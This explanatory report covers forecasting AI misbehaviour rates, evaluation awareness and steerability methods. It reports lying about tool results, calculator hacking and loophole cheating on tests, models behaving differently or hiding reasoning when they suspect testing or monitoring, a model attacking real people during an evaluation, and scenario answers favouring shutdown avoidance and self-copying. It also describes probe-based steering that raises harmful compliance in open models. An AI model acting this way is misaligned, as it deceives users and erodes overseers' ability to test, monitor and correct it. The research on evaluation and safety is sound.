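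This solves much of the problem of choosing situations, since the sample already contains homework questions, arguments and occasional requests for phishing emails in roughly their real proportions. It assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. The researchers also replay only one reply per conversation, so they can't see how users would respond to it. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

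Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and anything with a file attached. The forecasts therefore cover only part of ChatGPT's use, though a large part.

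The researchers froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but made those for the earlier models with the results already available. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

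| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted this to within 5%. A developer with that forecast could have worked on the problem before release or delayed the launch.

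Williams and colleagues also checked whether the method could predict if a rate would rise or fall. They compared it with OpenAI's challenging prompts, which cover nine categories of forbidden content. Over three launches, the real rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. Its one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, the launch with blind forecasts, and the method got all four right. With smaller changes included, it was right in 20 of 27 cases, against 16 for the challenging prompts.

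### Where the forecasts failed

The worst error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This form of reward hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast that its rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Chance can't explain an error this large. In a sample of 200,000 replies, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to three or four cases, and a rate of 35.2 to about 70. Williams and colleagues looked for the cause by running GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, so that only the simulated environment differed from actual use. Most of the largest errors remained. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that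 the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since corrected. If they are right, future forecasts should be better. But before release, a developer could not have known that the forecast of 1.7 was badly wrong.

The method also failed an important test. Its designers had predicted before the test that it would beat a forecast of no change, which assumes that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last. On their chosen measure of accuracy, the simulation did slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three.

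Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They improved the simulation after the launch and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the results. Later they corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts, which made the comparison less favourable to their method. The simulation had no significant advantage over the no-change forecast at any of these stages.

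The simulation predicted large changes well but did not beat a forecast of no change, partly because many rates stayed almost the same. Nine of the 20 behaviours changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and the no-change forecast was closer for six of them. The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 that changed more. Across all 20, 15 of the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of two, compared with 13 for the no-change forecast. The simulation's worst error was a factor of 21, while the no-change forecast was never off by much more than a factor of five.

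The result also depends on how the forecasts are scored. The registered test gives more weight to common behaviours, so the poor forecast for made-up facts lowered the simulation's score about as much as the excellent forecast for lying about tools raised it. OpenAI cares more about large changes, with some reason, since those should affect a decision to release. But nobody knows before release which behaviours will change a lot. A developer who sees a forecast of a large rise has to decide whether to believe it, and one launch with blind forecasts is little evidence for that decision.

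Forecasting is difficult partly because behaviour rates change even after a model is released. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, rates varied more from week to week for a single model than between one model and the next. Changes in what users ask may account for some of this, and OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, which should be closest to those the new model will receive.

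### Agents and outside testers

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and each result depends on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could also cause the harm that the researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to online services.

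They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. A third model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. With all the extra material, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the material, the figure was 11.6%. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past sessions, the misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but reproducing the behaviour of a model already in use is easier than forecasting that of a new one.

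People outside the company can't see its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent OpenAI data. Predictions based on WildChat still correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An outside auditor could use WildChat to spot a large problem, but would struggle to check a developer's exact figures.

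### What a clean test can rule out

A developer may test a model 3,000 times for a dangerous behaviour and never see it. That doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the behaviour has probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials the limit is 1 in 1,000, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to 1 in a million, the developer would need 3 million clean trials.

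Large samples have the same limit. OpenAI says Deployment Simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing even one such failure, but a product with a billion conversations a month would produce about 100 in that time.

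Detecting unknown kinds of misbehaviour takes even more data, because an audit has to notice them without being told what to look for. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed the audit would reliably catch a new behaviour only if it appeared at least 10 times, which let them rule out new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

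The 3/n limit also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Attackers break this condition because they search for inputs that cause failures and then reuse them. Researchers can test risky situations more heavily and correct for the imbalance. They can also estimate how often the rarest failures occur from the prompts that come closest to causing them. Both approaches need further assumptions.

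### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, even very many clean trials may reveal little about its behaviour in use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

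A model can consider whether a situation is a test without concluding that it is, and the 96% doesn't show that the model behaved any differently as a result. But suppose, as a worst case, that a model recognises 96% of its test situations, never misbehaves in those, and never suspects a test in real use. Only 120 of 3,000 clean trials would then be informative, so the 3/n upper limit would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40, or 25,000 failures in a million uses. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean trials could establish a limit.

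Testers can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that in AISI's tests the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. A tester who searched only for explicit remarks would have wrongly concluded that awareness was becoming less common.

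Anthropic's auditors also look for test awareness inside the model, using tools that read its internal states. A judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have shaped a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that these scores don't show whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader would need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct the test results.

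There is some evidence that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt saying that the environment measured agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only cut the rate from 57% to 53%. The results come from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

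OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' decisions in similar situations across the two settings, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one, and true and false descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. These agents may have misunderstood the task and tried to solve the wrong one.

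The belief that a situation is simulated can also make a model more dangerous. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. But it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its belief in a simulation can't fully explain its behaviour. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of a real problem, even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated.

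Anthropic's assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models also concluded that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is, so developers can't correct the results by scaling them up or down by a fixed amount.

Deployment Simulation avoids much of the problem because the model answers messages from real users. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests. The model seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

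Replaying conversations can still miss deception, because graders look for it in the model's written reasoning, and a model may leave the important part out. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Old conversations also contain few of the situations that matter most, such as a real opportunity to sabotage a safety test or attack someone's computer. Developers have to construct these situations, and GPT-5.2 recognised such tests more than 99.9% of the time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore lists Deployment Simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and adversarial audits. Developers can now forecast common faults in ordinary conversation and check the forecast within weeks, but for rare and serious acts by agents they still have to rely largely on tests that the model can recognise.

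## Steerability: whether people can change what a model does

Suppose a developer finds before release that when users ask for a phishing email and say it is for staff training, its model complies 20% of the time. The developer wants to cut that to 1%, so it adds a line to the system prompt. The line might cut the rate only to 5%, or work in English but not in Polish. It might also make the model refuse a bank's security team that really does train staff. A user might be able to override the line by adding one of their own.

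Steerability is how reliably and precisely an available intervention moves a model's behaviour to a chosen target without unwanted side effects. Assessing it requires knowing which targets people can reach, how reliably they reach them, what else changes, and who can make the change. The answers depend on the intervention as well as the model, so a claim that a model is steerable means little unless it names the intervention and the target.

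### What a model can produce and what its users get

When a user gets a poor result, either the model couldn't produce a better one or the user couldn't get the model to produce it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, split the user's shortfall into these two parts:

r\*(X) − r(h) = [r\*(X) − r\*(S)] + [r\*(S) − r(h)]

Here r is the score the user would give an output, and h is the output the user ends up with. X is the set of all possible outputs, S is the set the model can produce, and r\*(X) and r\*(S) are the best scores in each set. The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap.

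For example, a bank's trainer wants a practice phishing email and would give a perfect one 10 points. The best email the model can write would get 9, but the trainer ends up with one worth 5. Of the 5-point shortfall, 1 point is the producibility gap and 4 are the steerability gap. If the bank switched to a model that could write the perfect email, and the trainer still got a 5, the producibility gap would fall to 0 and the steerability gap would grow to 5.

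The steerability gap is hard to measure because researchers rarely know exactly what a user wants or what the best available output would be. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by taking one of a model's outputs as a target and asking people to make the same model reproduce it. The model has already produced the target, so the producibility gap is zero, and any difference between the target and what people get is the steerability gap.

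The main experiment used ten image generators, which turn a written description into a picture. The 277 participants tried to reproduce 554 target images, with five attempts at each, and other people rated the results. The raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They would have been very unsatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no progress.

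Bad descriptions were only part of the problem, since in 54% of cases raters thought a participant's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model made from it. Participants also learned little from seeing their results. Vafa and colleagues had a language model reword each first prompt without seeing the target or any of the pictures. With the same number of attempts, this blind rewording achieved 52% of the improvement that people made between their first and best attempts. About half of the improvement may therefore have come from having more tries.

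Reproducing one exact picture is harder than most real tasks. Someone who wants a picture of a dog on a beach would be happy with many different pictures, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users are disappointed.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller version with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get the model to rewrite a news headline to match a target version. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt was no more likely than chance to beat the first. But participants couldn't use words that appeared only in the target, which stopped them from dictating the answer but removed the most direct way to steer. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people struggle to convey a style indirectly than that they can't get the headline they want.

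A different interface can shrink the gap without changing the model. In a further experiment with 500 people, an image generator offered variations on its latest picture and participants chose the one they preferred. Vafa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide how large the variations should be. The final picture beat the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% when participants rewrote their prompts for the same generator.

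A developer can also make a model easier to steer by making it less useful. A model with only one possible output would have no steerability gap. When Vafa and colleagues limited the random starting points one image generator could use, people got closer to their targets, but the generator could produce fewer of the pictures someone might want. The two gaps therefore need separate measurements.

### Estimating which outputs a user can reach

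Vafa and colleagues chose targets they knew the model could produce, but developers usually don't know in advance what users can get out of a model. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues estimate this in *GENCTRL* (ICLR 2026), using ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots.

An output is reachable from a given starting conversation if some sequence of user inputs leads to it. A set of outputs is controllable if users can reach every output in it from any starting conversation. In practice, the requirement is looser, and users need only be able to reach each output from most starting conversations, such as nine in ten.

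Nobody can try every input, so the method relies on sampling. Take the formality of a text, which a scoring program rates from 0 to 1, and divide the scale into N equal bins. The researchers draw m inputs at random and record which bins the replies fall into. If a bin has a probability of at least p, the chance that all m replies miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing any of the N bins is then at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below a chosen error rate δ, the number of samples must satisfy

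m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and must also be at least N. With ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the researchers need 104 samples. With a single bin, the formula is the one behind the 3/n limit for behaviours that never appear in a test. To find what is controllable, the researchers repeat the process from many starting conversations and keep only the bins that they reached from every one.

Cheng and colleagues asked three small open models to write stories of a given formality, using 61 starting conversations and 204 samples from each. After each story, the model received an automatic message stating how formal the story was and how formal it should have been. With a plain request, none of the models covered the whole range of formality within five turns. When the request included five worked examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered all of it, but SmolLM3-3B covered only 57%.

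A model can cover the full range of formality and still not give users what they ask for. If a request for 0.3 produced 0.8 and a request for 0.8 produced 0.3, both values would be reachable, but a user who asked for one would get the other. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the formality requested and the formality delivered. Larger Qwen3 models covered more of the range, but even the 14-billion-parameter version missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking a formality at random. The feedback also caused overshooting. A model told that its story was too formal could make the next one far too casual.

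The guarantee holds only for the inputs, starting conversations and scoring program that the researchers chose. It can show that ordinary requests are unlikely to produce a given output, but, like any clean test result, it can't rule out that an attacker might find an unusual prompt that does.

### Instructions, training and activations

People can steer a language model by changing its prompt, its weights or its activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Writing an instruction in the prompt is the easiest method and takes no technical skill. Further training requires examples or ratings and access to the weights, though some methods use fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. The effects of training last, but more training can reverse them, including a learned tendency to refuse some requests. Activation steering changes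 the activations while leaving the weights and the prompt as they are.

A common form of activation steering begins with pairs of opposite answers. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example of a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week. Researchers run the model on the question once with the impatient answer and once with the patient one, and record the activations at one layer of the network. They subtract the second set from the first and average the differences over many such questions:

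s = average of (a⁺ − a⁻)

The result, s, is a steering vector. While the model writes, software replaces the activations a at that layer with a + λs. A positive λ should make the model more impatient, and a negative λ more patient. The further λ is from zero, the more the activations change.

*Comparing instructions with steering vectors.* *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called SteerEval, which sets targets at three levels of detail. For the trait of autonomy, the broadest target is to express autonomy in any way, the next is to express it through self-directed choice, and the narrowest is to use the word "self-authored". Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 4 on hitting the target, following the user's request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.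 The table gives the personality results for Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models.

| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Written instruction | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Average-difference vector | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Vector trained on preferred answers | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

For the two broader targets, the vectors did about as well as a written instruction. For exact wording, the average-difference vector had no effect, while the instruction still worked just as well because it can name the word. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models. They also found that a stronger push increased the target trait, but beyond a certain point it made the replies less fluent and less responsive to the user's request.

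Steering can fail because it is too weak or too strong. If the target is to use emojis, for example, steering too weakly produces none and steering too strongly produces nothing else. For *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered replies from three small models, using 150 target concepts and many strengths. A reply succeeded if it contained the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Between 11% and 23% of replies succeeded, depending on the model and the type of steering vector.

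Those rates include every strength that Fan and colleagues tried, so someone who tuned the strength would do better. But the best strength for one concept was often wrong for another, and it varied somewhat between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the effect from too weak to too strong. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters had the lowest success rates, which fits the SteerEval results.

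A steering vector can work on average and still push some replies in the opposite direction. Braun looked for the reason by testing Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. The vector is an average of the differences between positive and negative answers, so it works well only if those differences point in roughly the same direction. Braun measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two differences point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Behaviours with more agreement were easier to steer and had fewer replies that moved the wrong way.

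Braun also tried seven ways of writing the prompts that produce the vector. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so better prompts probably won't solve the problem. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. The evidence is a correlation in one fairly old model, but it suggests that a vector is likely to be unreliable if the differences are inconsistent, which a developer can check before using it.

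In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how much steering vectors reduce a model's accuracy. Raj tried both to increase and to decrease seven behaviours in each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, making 56 cases. For each case, Raj looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping accuracy losses on three general benchmarks within a limit, then tested that setting unchanged on new questions. A setting passed if it still moved the behaviour in the intended direction and the losses stayed within the limit.

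With accuracy loss limited to one percentage point, Raj found no useful setting in 32 of the 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 settings (37.5%) passed. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed (72.7%), and with five points, 43 of 56 (76.8%). The behavioural effect held up in 23 of the 24 settings chosen under the one-point limit, so nearly all the failures under that limit came from lost accuracy. Some of those settings may have failed even though their true loss was within the limit, because Raj required statistical confidence that it was, and that is hard to get for a loss as small as one point.

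Settings that protected the three benchmarks still lowered performance elsewhere, which a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed. Under the three-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average. That test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is more informative than the individual results.

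The main behaviour tests were multiple-choice, and the effects did not always carry over to free-form answers. Another language model rated free-form replies from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour. Steering changed sycophancy in both directions as intended. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 without steering to 2.51. Hallucination went up whichever way Raj steered. A developer who relied on the multiple-choice results might have added a vector to increase refusals and seen no increase in real conversations.

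A written instruction is usually the best of these methods to try first, especially when the target is specific. It requires no access to the model's internals and did well at every level of SteerEval. But SteerEval tests one instruction in one exchange, with nobody trying to undo it.

### Who can steer

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) found that a short instruction had a very large effect on a model's answers to 76 written scenarios. The scenarios give a model an incentive to preserve its own power, for example by avoiding shutdown, evading monitoring or copying itself to another machine. Many AI safety researchers worry about such strategies because they would help with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

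Hoscilowicz added one of two short instructions to the end of each scenario. One told the model to put completing its objective first and to preserve its ability to act. The other told it to be transparent, accept being overridden and avoid a list of power-preserving actions. A second language model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed a power-preserving strategy. It found such strategies in 81.69% of answers with the first instruction and 2.82% with the second for the 30-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba.

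These percentages match 58 and 2 answers out of 71, although the test has 76 scenarios. Refusals rose only from 9 answers to 14, so the model mostly did the task without the forbidden strategies rather than declining it. The difference in results between the two instructions is far too large to be chance, but the exact rates are much less certain. For example, 2 answers out of 71 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%.

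Hoscilowicz does not report how often the model showed the behaviour when given neither instruction, so we can't tell how much of the 79-point gap came from one instruction suppressing the behaviour and how much from the other provoking it. The model also gave only one answer per scenario, the judge may have made mistakes, and different wording might have changed the rates. Most importantly, the model only wrote about what it would do, which is weak evidence of how an agent with real access to a computer would act.

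In the base version of the same Qwen3 model, which has had no post-training, the rate fell from 60.00% to 25.35%, a gap of about 35 points. Post-training more than doubled that gap, probably because it teaches a model to follow instructions. Both Qwen3 sizes, 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, responded strongly after post-training. Hoscilowicz takes this as evidence that greater capability need not make a model harder to control. That is reasonable for these models, but both are small by current standards, and their rates under the restraining instruction, 4.23% and 2.82%, differ by a single answer.

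A model that follows instructions well can follow harmful ones too. Hoscilowicz therefore distinguishes authorised steerability, which is how reliably a model's builders and legitimate users can get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, which is how easily attackers can get behaviour the developer has disallowed, for example through a jailbreak. Developers want high authorised steerability and low unauthorised steerability, but the same methods often work for both kinds of steering. If one sentence can make a model refuse to write phishing emails, a different sentence may make it comply.

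The Qwen3 experiment shows only that text can push the model either way. Both instructions came at the end of the scenario, and neither had more authority. To measure the difference between authorised and unauthorised steerability, a tester would put the developer's rule in the system prompt and an attacker's instruction in the user's message, then count how often the model follows each. A model that always obeyed the system prompt could be easy for the developer to steer but hard for the attacker.

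Published weights make this separation much harder, because the developer can't control the system prompt, prevent retraining, or see what people do with the model. Hoscilowicz notes that the only current protection in wide use is to keep the weights private and let people use the model through the developer's servers. The developer can then watch for misuse and update the safeguards, though attackers can still try to get around them with prompts. Researchers are also working on ways to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights, and on models that stop working properly if someone retrains them. Removing the knowledge would make the model less capable for everyone, including legitimate users who need that knowledge.

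### Using predictions to steer

Steering by trial and error wastes a lot of computation, because people usually have to wait for a complete reply to see whether an intervention worked. Fan and colleagues trained a program to predict from the model's activations during the first few tokens whether an attempt would be too weak, successful or too strong. On concepts it had not seen in training, the program scored about 0.7 out of 1 on a measure that weights the three outcomes equally. When they used it to choose which steering strengths to try, they achieved about 98% of the success of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as much text.

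Predictions can also guide a reply while the model is writing it. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, studied four open reasoning models and six behaviours, including compliance with harmful requests. The same prompt often led to different behaviour on different runs, so in many cases the model's behaviour was not determined until partway through its reasoning.

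To find out when a behaviour becomes likely during a reply, researchers stopped the model after each sentence, let it finish the reply ten times and counted how often the behaviour appeared. In one example, the model complied with a harmful request in 70% of continuations when its reasoning began with "Okay, so I need to", and in 40% when it began with "Alright, so I need to". With only ten continuations each, that difference could easily be chance, but the method can track larger changes through a reply.

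Generating ten completions of a reply after every sentence takes far too much computation for a product, so Kortukov and colleagues trained probes, small programs that read a model's activations and estimate the chance that the behaviour will appear later. The probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the behaviour. For every model and behaviour, their probability estimates were also closer to the truth than always guessing the average. This second test matters because when a behaviour is very common or very rare, always giving the same answer would also achieve high accuracy.

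Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour is already visible, were much worse at predicting it in advance. Standard steering vectors also come from activations on text that already shows the behaviour. Kortukov and colleagues argue that such vectors represent what the text already contains, and that it is better to steer using representations of what the model is about to do.

Their own method doesn't alter the activations at all:

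1. The model writes several candidates for its next sentence.
2. A probe reads the activations for each candidate and estimates how likely the behaviour is to follow.
3. The software keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, or the highest if the aim is to encourage the behaviour.
4. The model continues from that sentence, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

Steering cut an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's compliance with harmful requests from 70.2% to 29.0%. Other results were weaker. In Qwen3-14B, steering reduced the rate of following instructions that an attacker had hidden in the input only from 79.3% to 72.7%.

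Sentence selection did less damage to the text than steering vectors did. Kortukov and colleagues compared the two methods in 12 tests on the DeepSeek model, using perplexity as a rough measure of quality. Steering vectors raised perplexity in 9 of the tests and sentence selection in 1. But with sentence selection, up to 15% of the model's replies in one of the tests no longer followed the required format. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, steering vectors had a stronger effect than sentence selection on three of the six behaviours. For the other three, steering vectors ruined almost every reply, while sentence selection still worked.

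Sentence selection can only choose among sentences that the model might have written anyway. Suppose each candidate has a 20% chance of leading towards a refusal. With five candidates, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one does falls to 0.5%, and even a perfect probe would usually have no such sentence to choose. The model also has to write roughly five times as much text to produce five candidates.

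A developer could run this method on its own servers without giving users access to it. But anyone who downloads an open model can train the same probes and select for the opposite behaviour. When Kortukov and colleagues did this with the DeepSeek model, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 70.2% to 89.5%.

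## Why an answer to one question does not answer the others

A developer may know that a model can write a working phishing email without knowing how often it will write one, or whether a line in the system prompt would stop it. Capability, behaviour rates and steerability are different properties of a model, and two models can match on one while differing on another.

### Three summaries of one model

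In principle, a table could describe a model's behaviour completely. It would have a row for every situation the model could face, including the prompt, the tools and the conversation so far, and each row would list the chance of every possible reply. Nobody could write this table out.

Capability depends on the most favourable rows. For a given task,

C = max over e of P(success | the model attempts the task under e)

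where e is one way of eliciting the task, such as a certain prompt with certain tools. Poor results in other rows don't lower C.

A behaviour rate is an average over the rows that come up in use. In shorter notation, the earlier formula is

B = Σ w(s) × P(behaviour | s)

where w(s) is the share of situation s in the deployment distribution. A row that almost never comes up has almost no effect on B, even if it is the one where the model does its best work.

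Steerability compares behaviour with and without an intervention. The simplest part of it is the size of the effect:

E = B − Bᵢ

where Bᵢ is the behaviour rate with intervention i in place. A full assessment would also cover how close Bᵢ comes to the target and what else changes.

The highest number in a list doesn't determine the average, so C doesn't determine B. The average before a change doesn't determine the average after it, so B doesn't determine E. Training can also alter the rows for ordinary requests while leaving the best row almost unchanged, which is roughly what refusal training does.

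Even though one answer doesn't logically settle another, the two may be correlated. Height doesn't determine weight, for example, but taller people are heavier on average. More capable models might likewise behave better or worse on average, which can only be determined from data.

### An invented example

In an invented example, three models each solve 90% of a set of programming tasks honestly. Testers then add a loophole to each task, such as a test file that the model can edit so that any program passes. They count how often each model uses the loophole, first with no instruction about it and then after being told not to.

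| Model | Tasks solved honestly | Uses the loophole | Uses it when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.95% |
| B | 90% | 40% | 38% |
| C | 90% | 40% | 2% |

A and B differ only in behaviour. They are equally capable, and the instruction removes 5% of the cheating in each. B and C differ only in steerability. They have the same capability and the same initial rate of cheating, but the instruction removes 5% of B's cheating and 95% of C's.

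A capability benchmark would rank the three models equally. A behaviour test without the instruction would distinguish A from the other two but give B and C the same score. If a company ran 10,000 such tasks with the instruction, it would get about 3,800 cheated results from B and 200 from C. To use B safely, the company would have to remove the loopholes or find a stronger intervention.

Forecasting a behaviour accurately is also different from being able to change it. Suppose the developer had predicted that B would use the loophole 39% of the time and C 5%. The forecast for B is very good, but the developer still can't do much about the behaviour. The developer can cut C's rate to 2% by adding one sentence, even though the forecast for C is wrong by a factor of eight. OpenAI accurately forecast how often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools, but, as with B, the forecast gave the company no method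 for lowering the rate.

Being easy to steer might even make a model harder to forecast. If one sentence can move C from 40% to 2%, other small differences in wording may move it too, and a developer can't anticipate every prompt that users and other companies will write.

### The orthogonality thesis

Philosophers have debated a stronger claim, the orthogonality thesis, since Bostrom proposed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something the agent values for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. On this view, a superintelligent machine could aim only to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent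 agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The claim about B and C above requires much less than this, only that two models with the same capability can behave differently. It doesn't depend on whether either model has a final goal or on what a superintelligence would do. The claim also covers steerability, which the orthogonality thesis leaves open. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

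Bostrom thinks people might still be able to predict how such agents would behave. They might predict an agent's behaviour from the goals its designers successfully gave it, or from the human mind it was copied from. They might also use instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and to keep its goals from changing. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice such reasons, so on this view greater capability would be some evidence about behaviour. This is compatible with the formal argument, because the prediction relies on an extra premise about how goal-directed agents reason.

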